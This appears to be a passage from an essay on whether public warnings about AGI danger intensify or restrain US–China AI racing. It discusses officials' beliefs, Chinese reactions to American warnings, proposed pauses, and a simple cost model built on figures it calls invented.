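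Safety messaging might even produce a saving. Many officials have heard from people who want them to build AI that it will be immensely powerful, and the companies lobby mostly about China, chips and deregulation. A warning about losing control adds what these officials haven't heard from either source. If it persuades an official and her counterpart in the rival state, it saves 3.1 a year per state.

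Safety messaging could still have some effect even in Washington, because officials can stop believing in the strategic prize, as some of Trump's advisers did in 2025, and start again when the models improve. When belief shifts like this, some people are always close to changing their minds, and a loud campaign could push them either way. Offices also change hands: Senator Bernie Sanders was already addressing "the new Democratic majority" in November 2026, and some of its members will soon run committees they have never run before.

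### An audience that may not be convinced

China offers the best reason to think the hazard remains. Its leaders mostly act on the minister's view, and jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies expect AGI but not superintelligence. Mint found engineers at leading Chinese labs who regard an AI apocalypse as something of a first-world problem, because they trail the Americans by months or more and think the technology is still immature. People who don't expect superintelligence have little reason to think that coming second is permanent. Changing their minds could draw China into a race that, on the available evidence, it hasn't yet joined.

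In the contest for AGI, safety messaging adds more in the rival country than at home. One more English-language essay for readers in Washington hardly matters there, but it also reaches Beijing, where it might matter.

Whether safety messaging adds anything depends on what Chinese officials think the writer's motives are. After Amodei called for a slower pace, a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed such American calls as "fearmongering" from a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival. NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes* notes that the essay by Chen Yixin, the state security minister, came out the day after Amodei's and did not mention the American calls. Officials who think a warning is a trick won't learn much about superintelligence from it, but they may still learn that the Americans think the stakes are very high, particularly when the writer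 uses the same text to ask Washington to withhold chips.

The Chinese government already discusses the risk of losing control of AI. In 2025 its cyberspace regulator wrote in its safety framework that AI might one day make sudden leaps in intelligence, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. A foreign warning about that risk would therefore add little. An essay explaining that a lead of a few months would decide which country dominates the century would introduce a claim the regulator hasn't made.

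This suggests that what is said matters more than how much is said. Samm Sacks of New America was in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant at one meeting told her that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. No safety group could have prevented the White House from writing that line.

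### What silence would cost

If everyone who worries about AGI stopped talking about it, Wang, Musk and Zuckerberg would carry on, as would the laboratories and their lobbyists. Officials would hear about the prize almost as soon as before but hear less about the danger, and the people in government who favour a slower pace would lose their best witnesses. Flyorov's letter also suggests that if well-known researchers abruptly went quiet, foreign intelligence services would probably notice and wonder why.

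Restraint also needs people who understand its purpose. In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry-wide cap on AI development, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. The bill hasn't passed and no cap exists, but either proposal seems unlikely to have appeared in a country where nobody had explained the reasons for it.

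We can use the contest to estimate roughly how often a warning must convey the danger to be worth giving. Suppose a warning makes both states adopt the belief sooner and has some chance, q, of also conveying the danger. During the extra time it holds the belief, each state spends 1.5 more a year if the danger is conveyed and 4.6 more if it isn't. Suppose also that without the warning, officials would have held the belief for two years before anyone made them take the danger seriously. A warning that conveys the danger saves each state 3.1 in each of those years.

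- If the warning brings the belief forward two months, speaking reduces total racing as long as q is above about 11%.
- If it brings the belief forward three years, q has to be above about 88%.

On these invented figures, a campaigner in Washington in late 2026 can fail to get the danger across eight times out of nine and still do more good than harm. Someone with a rare chance to brief an official who has never heard of AGI would have to succeed almost every time to do the same. The required success rate falls if the caution lasts longer than two years and rises if company heads would have conveyed the danger themselves, as Wang and Amodei now do to some extent.

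Following Karnofsky's advice to explain AI's danger whenever one explains its power raises q. The calculation is also a reason to choose the audience as carefully as the words, and to leave out the kinds of detail the MAUD Committee supplied: a date, a cost and a believable route to winning.
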